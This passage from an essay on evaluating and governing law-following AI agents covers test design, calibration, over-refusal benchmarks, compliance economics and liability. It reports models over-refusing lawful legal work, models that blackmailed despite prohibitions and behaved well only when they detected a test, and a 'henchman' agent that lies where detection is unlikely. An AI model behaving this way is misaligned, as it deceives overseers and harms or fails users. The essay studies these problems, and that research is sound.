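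Hui and colleagues matched their pictures so that the copyright notice was the main difference, and they gave every task a lawful solution. Pairs for an open-textured standard are harder to write because the tester has to know which fact is decisive. The two wheat traders would make a pair for spoofing, since their orders looked the same but only one would have withdrawn its bid when somebody traded against it.

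Each pair should come with a third version that adds an alarming but legally irrelevant detail to the lawful plan. For example, the order might be larger, or a manager might send an urgent message asking for the trade to be done that morning. If the agent refuses this version, it is reacting to the alarming detail.

Undue influence is harder to test with paired cases, because the Odorizzi court did not say how many of its seven signs were enough. Changing only the deadline might not change the outcome. A tester could instead write a series of cases, each adding one sign to the last. The series would start with the daytime office meeting with a night to think it over, and end with the late visit to an exhausted man with no time to call a lawyer. The first and last cases have fairly clear answers, and the agent should become more hesitant as signs are added. If it is comfortable with four signs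 but refuses at two, it has not learned the standard.

### Finding lawful cases with reliable labels

Enforcement records contain so few lawful examples that a tester has to look for them elsewhere. The most reliable labels come from safe harbours, provisions that treat conduct as lawful if it meets stated conditions. The Etridge procedure for banks works much like a safe harbour, so a test could pair a loan guaranteed by a wife who had private advice from a solicitor with the same loan without that advice. An agent that turns down both is too cautious, however worrying the family's finances look.

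Permissions written into a statute or regulation, like the HIPAA provisions that allow a nurse to report poor sterilisation to the state, serve the same purpose. So do examples in official guidance, such as the CFTC's description of a hedger who orders more than she needs.

A court's dismissal of a complaint can supply a test case of lawful conduct if the test keeps to the facts alleged. The D-Link ruling could be used to test whether an agent treats a security flaw as an unfair practice when nobody has alleged a loss or an intrusion. But an agent that asks a lawyer before selling a camera with such a flaw has not made a mistake, because the judge decided only that this complaint was insufficient.

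Acquittals are the weakest source, since juries don't explain them. A tester who wants to use one should have lawyers read the record and say whether the conduct would have been lawful even if everything the prosecution alleged were true. If the lawyers can't agree, the case belongs with the unsettled ones.

### Rulings after training ends

A model trained on text about a case may correctly name the winner without being able to work it out. When Demir gave models only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, the strongest picked the correct holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. But hiding the names and citations in the full passage lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, so the models did not depend heavily on recall. Recall could affect an agent test more, since a famous case like Coscia's is recognisable from its facts.

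Testing on cases decided after the model's training data ends reduces the risk of memorisation. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a sudden drop in performance after that date strongly suggests memorisation, but that the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. The company may have trained the model further on newer material, even by accident, if users typed it into a chatbot. Many agents can also search the web, so the tester has to block pages published after the date of the imagined decision, or the agent can look up the result.

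Testers should score an agent differently on two kinds of later rulings. Some apply settled law to new facts, and an agent that understands the earlier cases should get these right. Others settle an open question or overturn lower courts' decisions. Before the Supreme Court's ruling in Waller-Edwards, an agent advising a British bank had good reason to follow the Court of Appeal. Marking that advice wrong would penalize the agent for failing to predict the reversal. It would be fairer to ask how likely the agent thought a reversal was.

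There will never be many new rulings to test on. If an agent predicts 28 of 40 correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 53% to 83%. The score is also likely to understate how well the agent handles everyday situations, because disputes that reach judgment tend to be close.

### Calibration

An owner can use an agent's stated confidence to decide when a lawyer should step in, but only if the agent is calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines a calibrated model as one whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. To check this, the tester collects every plan that the agent rated about 70% likely to be lawful. Out of 100 such plans, about 70 should be lawful. If only 55 are, the agent is overconfident, and a firm that lets it act alone at 70% is taking a larger risk than it realizes.

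Testers usually divide the answers into ten bands of confidence and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. Demir measured this for Qwen3-8B, a small model that a law firm could run on its own computers. Before training on the task, its confidence was off by 50 points on average. Training on the right answers cut the error to 2.3 points, and training only on another model's probabilities cut it to 2.5.

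The two trained versions were almost equally well calibrated, but one was right 74.9% of the time and the other 63.8%. Calibration doesn't measure how well an agent can tell lawful plans from unlawful ones. In the test with 200 lawful and 100 unlawful situations, an agent that always answered "67% likely to be lawful" would be perfectly calibrated but useless. So the tester also has to check that the agent rates lawful plans higher than unlawful ones.

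An agent that is well calibrated on a test may not be well calibrated in deployment. Suppose an agent calibrated on the test above gives a plan a 30% chance of being unlawful. If only 1% of situations at work are unlawful, and the agent's evidence means the same thing there, the right figure is about 0.9%. An agent that kept saying 30% would send its owner to a lawyer far too often. The developer can correct for this if they know the share of unlawful situations at work, but measuring that share requires the same random checks of real conduct, which enforcement records can't replace.

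### When lawyers disagree about the label

All these measures need a right answer, and for many test cases that answer will come from lawyers. They disagree more than a tester might hope. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law read court decisions and judged whether each passage applied a particular article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of the passages. Since they would have agreed on about half by chance, this is a weak result. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33:

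κ = (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.33

The paper links the 339 disputed passages to Hart's penumbra and treats them as real legal uncertainty rather than mistakes. Some may still be mistakes, or may have left out something the readers needed.

Agreement was higher in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), where three legal experts rated how well excerpts from AI systems' technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act. They reached 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale, but according to the paper this is still too low for strong conclusions. Researchers often have only one person label legal texts or don't report agreement, according to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025).

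Disagreement between lawyers limits what a score can show. If two lawyers agree on 67% of a set of cases, an agent that agrees with one of them on 70% is doing about as well as another lawyer would. Agreement of 95% would be suspicious, because the agent had probably learned that lawyer's habits or seen the labels.

A tester can count a case as settled only when the lawyers agree almost unanimously, and move the rest to the unsettled group. For unsettled cases, the votes themselves are the useful data. *Mining Legal Arguments* had an arbiter resolve every disagreement, which suits a study that needs one label per text but would discard what a test of doubt is meant to measure. If six of ten commodities lawyers think a plan is lawful, an agent that estimates a 60% chance that it is lawful is closer to expert opinion than one that estimates 95%. Asking each lawyer for a probability would be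 better still, because six lawyers who barely lean towards "lawful" and six who are certain of it produce the same vote, but should lead an agent to behave quite differently.

### How often models refuse lawful requests

Research on excessive refusal began with chatbots, as Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. XSTest, from 2023, had 250 safe, hand-written prompts and showed that models often refused because of a single word, as when somebody asks how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench later used automatic rewriting to produce 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public collections and found the classic refusal tests close to saturated, so they can no longer be used to distinguish between good models.

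Some small models that firms run privately still refuse legitimate legal work. Kucherenko and colleagues asked four of them to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English versions. When the user first said that they worked as legal counsel for a national supreme court, it refused 69%. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 8B refused almost none, with or without that statement. The user's job has no bearing on whether a published judgment may be summarised, so a matched test should include irrelevant changes of this kind. On OR-Bench prompts, two of the models refused more often after a polite statement of legal authority than after an explicit attempt to switch off their safeguards.

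Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed without legitimate authority or open to a justified exception. They refused 75.4% of the time, and in most cases they had engaged with the reason the rule might not deserve obedience. Only some of these refusals are over-compliance in the legal sense, because an unjust rule may still be the law, and an agent that declines to break it is complying. Only the requests where the rule has an exception bear on case law, because courts create exceptions and an agent that ignores them will refuse conduct the law allows.

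Among agents with tools, Asif and colleagues found over-refusal rates from 7% to 33%.

| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

Most of the models that refused most often also did the most harm. They seem to be bad at telling requests they should refuse from those they should carry out, and making such a model more cautious would only replace unsafe acts with needless refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to what one would expect of a cautious model, with few unsafe acts and a fair number of needless refusals.

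Attempts to make an agent safer can also make it refuse ordinary tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents up to 20 examples of refusal before assigning them ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of these tasks without the examples and 14.8% with all 20, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate rose only to 0.8%. An agent that receives many enforcement cases before it starts work could also start refusing ordinary tasks, since nearly all of those cases describe conduct to avoid. Nobody seems to have tested this.

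Restrictions outside the model can also prevent lawful business, even if the agent itself never refuses. In *TradeGauntlet*, automatic order checks eliminated every conduct alert but also reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's lawful two-sided trading by about 15%. A developer can measure the lost business by running the same lawful tasks with the restriction on and off and comparing the results. The developer can then weigh that loss against the violations that the restriction stops, using the same *k* as before.

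## How close to an uncertain line should an agent act?

An agent that estimates legal risk perfectly still has to decide how much risk to take. If a plan has a 30% chance of being unlawful, the agent could go ahead, scale the plan back or ask someone. Companies face the same choice, and economists have worked out how an uncertain law affects it.

### Why uncertainty leads to both errors

Richard Craswell and John Calfee modeled a company that cares only about its average profit and chooses how to act before it knows where a court will put the limit. Their influential analysis appears in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). The mathematics is also in their working paper for the FTC's Bureau of Economics, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

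Suppose an AI sales agent can choose how hard to press customers to decide quickly, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each point earns its company $10 per customer. The legal limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 8. If the agent exceeds it, the company pays a fixed sanction. The table gives the average profit per customer.

| Pressure | Chance of exceeding the limit | Sanction of $80 | Sanction of $50 | Sanction of $30 |
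|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | **$40** | $40 | $40 |
| 6 | 50% | $20 | $35 | $45 |
| 8 | 100% | $0 | $30 | $50 |
| 10 | 100% | $20 | **$50** | **$70** |

With a sanction of $80, the company does best at 4, well below the average limit of 6. Going from 4 to 5 would earn $10 but add a 25% chance of paying $80, which costs $20 on average. With a sanction of $30, it does best at 10, beyond any possible limit.

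The second result would occur even without uncertainty. If everybody knew that the limit was 6, the company would still make $70 by going to 10 and only $60 by stopping at 6. The $50 column shows the effect of uncertainty alone. A company that knew the limit was 6 would stop there and earn $60, rather than go to 10 and earn $50. When the limit is uncertain, the only safe choice is 4, which earns $40, so the company goes to 10. In this example, uncertainty causes under-compliance when the sanction is between $40 and $60, and over-compliance when it is higher.

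Calfee and Craswell explain the two errors with one expression. Let *x\** be the level of conduct that is best for society, *L*(*x*) the harm at level *x*, and *F*(*x*) the chance that the limit turns out to be below *x*. If a violator has to pay for all the harm, the company's incentive to go beyond *x\** is

[1 − *F*(*x\**)] *L′*(*x\**) − *F′*(*x\**) *L*(*x\**)

where the prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the extra harm that the company can expect not to pay for, since a court may find no violation. The second is the whole bill multiplied by the added chance of receiving it. If the first term is larger, the company under-complies, and if the second is larger, it over-complies.

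If violators pay only for the harm above the limit, a company just over the line owes almost nothing, so the second term disappears and uncertainty always encourages under-compliance. If the sales company pays $10 for each point over the limit, it does equally well anywhere from 8 to 10. At $20 a point, it does best at 6. The doubling follows a traditional recommendation to divide the penalty by the chance of punishment, which is one half at 6. Calfee and Craswell show that this raises the penalty too much when violators pay for all the harm, and that the right multiplier may be less than 1.

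A developer who puts a penalty into an agent's reward must also choose between a fixed penalty and one that grows from zero. A fixed penalty makes the agent retreat from the line or, if the penalty is too small, ignore the line. A growing penalty can hold the agent near the line, but an agent at 6 still breaks the law half the time. An incentive that economists would call efficient may therefore not make an agent obey the law.

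### Holmes's bad man and Hart's view of law

The company in the example treats the sanction as a price. If authorities noticed only a quarter of violations, an $80 sanction would have the same effect as a $20 one, and the company would move from 4 to 10 even though the law had not changed.

In an 1897 essay, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else must look at it as a "bad man" does, "who cares only for the material consequences". On this view, a legal duty is just a prediction that a court will make you suffer if you act in a certain way. Hart thought this left out the people who treat the law as a reason for action, using it to guide their own conduct and to criticise other people's. He called this attitude the internal point of view. People can hold it without believing that the law is morally right.

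O'Keefe and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish two kinds of agent. An "AI henchman" is loyal only to the person it works for, and obeys the law when a violation would probably harm that person more than it helped. A law-following agent obeys even when a violation would probably benefit that person overall. People disagree about whether an AI system can truly hold Hart's point of view, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers can build one that acts as if it did.

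The two views give a developer different training targets. A henchman needs an estimate of the chance of punishment. For example, authorities recorded 60% of one company's false health claims when it advertised them and 6% when it made them by phone. If a false claim earns $100 and the fine is $1,000, the expected fine is $600 for an advertisement and $60 for a call, so an agent with the henchman's target would advertise honestly and lie on the phone. A law-following agent needs an estimate of whether a court that knew all the facts would find a violation. That estimate doesn't depend on the chance of detection, so both claims get the same penalty in training.

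An agent that aims only to spare its owner trouble can also over-comply. The trading firm DRW spent just over five years defending bids that a judge found lawful. Such an agent might refuse to place bids like these, while an agent that aims to follow the law could place them, with some caution because no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

A developer who trains an agent directly on enforcement records, without correcting for the violations that authorities miss, accidentally gives it something close to the henchman's target. Better labels only partly fix this, because the agent may still learn to satisfy the recogniser instead of the law. Developers can test for this by giving the agent the same tempting task with and without signs that somebody is monitoring it. A law-following agent would do the same thing both times.

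### What a law-following agent does when the law is unclear

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them legal rights, and to require developers to build agents that obey those duties. They consider this most important in government, because a human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, while an AI agent that follows such orders has neither. They also suggest penalties other than fines, such as giving people the right to cancel a disadvantageous contract that such an agent induced them to sign.

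O'Keefe and colleagues leave the treatment of unclear law as an open research question, but discuss two answers. The agent could rely on its own reading of the statutes and cases, or it could predict what a court would decide. Its own reading might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find prediction more appealing because courts have the authority to settle such questions. An agent can predict court decisions as Holmes's "bad man" does without sharing his motive for obeying the law, which is to avoid punishment.

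The prediction has to exclude some things that would help win a case. An agent should not treat a plan as lawful because it could hide the evidence, bribe the judge or obtain a pardon. US federal judges already make this kind of restricted prediction. When they have to apply state law to a question the state's courts have not settled, they estimate how the state's highest court would rule, and they could hardly base that estimate on a judge's willingness to take bribes.

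Many legal limits on the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court, so an agent using this method would have little to predict. An agent could also use a weak legal argument as an excuse, and a supervisor would need some way to tell that from an honest attempt to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may be unlawful, partly because it is hard to predict how a law will apply and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

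More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. One of their worries, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), was that agents that always obey the law would amount to perfect enforcement. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators may also have written some rules broadly because they expected officials to enforce them selectively. If software policed every website for breaches of European data protection law, rarely enforced provisions would have effects that nobody intended.

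This worry is a reason to decide which laws an agent must follow strictly. It is a weaker reason to train an agent on the chance of punishment, because that would excuse well-hidden fraud along with trivial breaches. Officials who overlook a driver slightly above the speed limit have decided that the breach matters little, but they can't have decided that about a false claim on a phone call they don't know about.

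### How careful is careful enough?

Much of the law depends on whether somebody behaved reasonably, and the workshop discussed how to apply that standard to agents. One approach is to compare a model's judgements with those of ordinary people. In one study, jurors deciding whether somebody had been negligent gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. Language models, like the jurors, gave more weight to how common the precaution was.

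Such agreement would help an agent predict a jury's decision, but agents may be capable of more care than people. Some scholars therefore want a standard that reflects what agents can do. Under one proposal, an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. The standard would then depend on how much of the activity AI systems perform. Suppose agents cause injury in 2% of cases and people in 1%. If agents handle a tenth of the cases, the average is 1.1%, and the agents are clearly worse than average. If they handle nine-tenths, the average is 1.9%, and the agents are only slightly worse than average, even though they still cause injury at twice the human rate.

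Under another proposal, the more reasonably an agent behaved, the less care a court would demand of its developer. This would reward developers whose agents behave reasonably, but the court would have to determine what was reasonable where the law was unclear, which is the same problem the agent faced.

### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on agents but doubts that developers can build agents that reliably obey them. One reason is that an agent that follows the letter of the law may look for the nearest plan that the wording allows, even if that plan defeats the law's purpose. Following the spirit of the law instead requires the agent to work out that purpose, which takes moral and social judgement. Hernandez Delgado concludes that teaching an agent to follow the law leads back to the problem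 of teaching it human values, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

Case law weakens this objection because judges have already connected the prohibition's purpose to particular facts. An agent that has read Coscia's case doesn't need its own theory of honest markets to see that a decoy order is still a decoy when the software cancels it a little later. But precedents leave many questions open, and the objection is strongest there, because an agent that reasons from purpose has to make choices that judges haven't made for it.

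Hernandez Delgado also points out that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that law is easier to instil than values. Law does have more authoritative texts, and courts to resolve disagreements about them. These help a developer decide what the agent should do, but they don't make the agent do it. In experiments that Hernandez Delgado cites, capable models resorted to blackmail despite explicit prohibitions, and others complied strategically when they detected a test. The result could be "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys during evaluation and stops when supervision weakens. Like Holmes's bad man, such an agent would obey only to avoid punishment, which in this case is failing the test. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants monitoring and restrictions on capabilities to continue after release.

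### Three policies for unsettled cases

An agent facing an uncertain limit can keep a margin from it, act on its best reading of the law, or refer the question to a person. The table applies these policies to the sales agent. The gains don't subtract any sanction, and the two referral rows assume the person's answer is correct.

| Policy | Pressure | Average gain per customer | Chance of a violation |
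|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a margin | 4 | $40 | 0% |
| Act on the best reading | 6 | $60 | 50% |
| Refer; the person can tell only whether the limit is above or below 6 | 4 or 6 | $50, less the cost of asking | 0% |
| Refer; the person can find the exact limit | 4 to 8 | $60, less the cost of asking | 0% |

A margin is simple and safe, but the company gives up $20 per customer compared with the average limit. A margin also works only for conduct that comes in degrees, such as how hard a sales agent presses a customer. Spoofing depends on whether a trading agent intends to cancel a bid, and that intent does not come in degrees. A margin would therefore mean avoiding orders that merely look suspicious, and so giving up lawful trades.

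An agent that acts on its best reading of the law recovers the lost business but often breaks the law. Copying the agent makes this worse because every copy reads the law the same way, whereas a thousand salespeople would read it slightly differently and some would stay within it. A thousand copies would all choose 6, so if a court set the limit at 5, every copy would have broken the law with every customer.

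Referral looks best in the table because the table assumes that the person knows something the agent doesn't. In a truly unsettled case, a lawyer doesn't know the answer either, but may still spot a fact that settles the case or estimate the odds better. Someone with authority in the company can also decide whether to accept the risk, a decision the agent shouldn't make for them.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues warn in their account of the workshop that asking a lawyer every time would be slow and expensive. But one answer can serve many customers. A $2,000 legal opinion that applies to 500 customers costs $4 per customer. Even if the lawyer can only say whether the limit is above or below 6, the answer adds $10 of lawful gain per customer, which is more than the opinion costs. The agent should store the answer as an internal rule, with its date and reasons, in case a later judgment changes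 it. To get a useful answer, the agent should send the lawyer its plan, the closest precedents on each side and the fact it is least sure about.

Sometimes the company can ask a regulator instead. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that legal uncertainty makes the people and companies subject to a law worse off when more serious violations are more likely to lead to enforcement or carry heavier sanctions. But uncertainty benefits those who are neutral about risk if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. Regulators approve few plans this way, though, and the permission may be narrow, as with the CFTC's no-action letters.

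The choice between the policies should depend mainly on who suffers if the agent is wrong. When a mistake would do lasting harm to somebody else, as when an exhausted customer signs away a house, the agent should keep a margin even if the law probably allows more. It can act on its best reading when the harm would be small, reversible and borne mostly by its own company, as with a contract clause that a court might refuse to enforce. Questions that will come up again are worth referring, and the agent can keep a margin while it waits. This applies only to unsettled cases, because avoiding conduct that is settled as lawful is over-compliance.

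### Who answers for the agent's acts

The company using an agent has a reason to choose its policy carefully, because the company will usually have to answer for the result. On 30 October 2026 the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual users. The four regulators cooperate through a forum called DRCF, whose *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains that the statement sets out how existing law applies to these agents. In November they followed it with a letter to ministers, DRCF (2026), on what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

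Two of the regulators have been more specific about responsibility. Under the competition authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for its agent's acts just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain, the data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that any organisation developing or deploying AI agents is responsible for their compliance with data protection law. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

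This kind of responsibility gives the business the incentives that Calfee and Craswell describe. The business will probably tell its agent to stay far from the line if a small violation could bring a very large fine, but it may tell the agent to ignore the line if it expects regulators to notice few violations. The comparison with an employee is also incomplete, because an employee who breaks the law may lose their job or be prosecuted. An agent faces neither, so its compliance depends on how its developer trained it and how the business supervises it.

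Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that make the underlying models. A small shop that buys a sales agent can change the agent's instructions and check its messages, but it cannot retrain the model. If the agent learned in training to hide its pressure tactics, fining the shop punishes the party least able to fix the problem. Some participants in the Cambridge workshop also doubted that lawsuits would change developers' conduct much, because insurers will pay many of the claims. Insurance seems to have done little to improve companies' cybersecurity.

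Hernandez Delgado suggests making the agent itself liable, with money set aside to pay claims. Spain already lets claimants sue some investment funds directly, although the funds are not legal persons. An agent could have a similar fund, and regulators could withdraw its licence after repeated violations. These measures would make compensation easier to collect, but they would deter the agent only if its training had made it care about the money or the licence.

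### How agents' conduct could change the law

The discussion so far has treated the limit as uncertain but fixed, but agents could also move it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles for advanced agents. They will be subject to the law in practice, because their acts can comply with it or break it. They will use the law, for example by making contracts or suing a supplier that fails to deliver. They will also help produce and enforce it, since law firms, courts and governments already use AI extensively. Kolt expects people and agents to reshape the legal order together, which the paper calls "legal coevolution".

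This is mostly a forecast, but a common policy among agents could affect precedents. If every sales agent stops at pressure level 4, no customer will sue over level 5 and no court will decide whether it is lawful, so the uncertainty will last as long as agents keep that margin. Jurors also seem to judge whether someone took reasonable care partly by what is common practice. If nearly all sellers stop at 4, a human seller who goes to 5 may look unreasonable, and the legal limit could move down to the level cautious developers chose for their agents. Agents that kept the same margin below the new limit would then stop even lower.

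Agents that act on their best reading would have the opposite effect and generate many disputes. A company running thousands of copies of an agent would care about more than the money at stake in each dispute, because a bad precedent would affect all its later sales. It could settle the cases it expected to lose and take the strong ones to judgment, so that the published decisions favoured its agents. Developers who later trained on those decisions would teach the next agents a more permissive line.

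Prediction could become circular. If an agent predicts a court's decision, and the judge uses a similar model for research or a first draft, the prediction may come true partly because the models share a bias. Kolt warns that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle, and easier for agents to manipulate. Checking the agent's predictions against actual judgments would not reveal this problem, because the predictions would be correct.

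Perfectly obedient agents also create a risk of centralisation. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling immediately changes the conduct of every law-following agent in the country. A mistaken ruling could then do far more harm than it does when people and companies respond at different speeds, and interested parties would have a strong motive to pressure the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. If an agent looks up precedents, its developer could also have a lawyer review any new ruling that would make previously forbidden conduct lawful before the agent acts on it.
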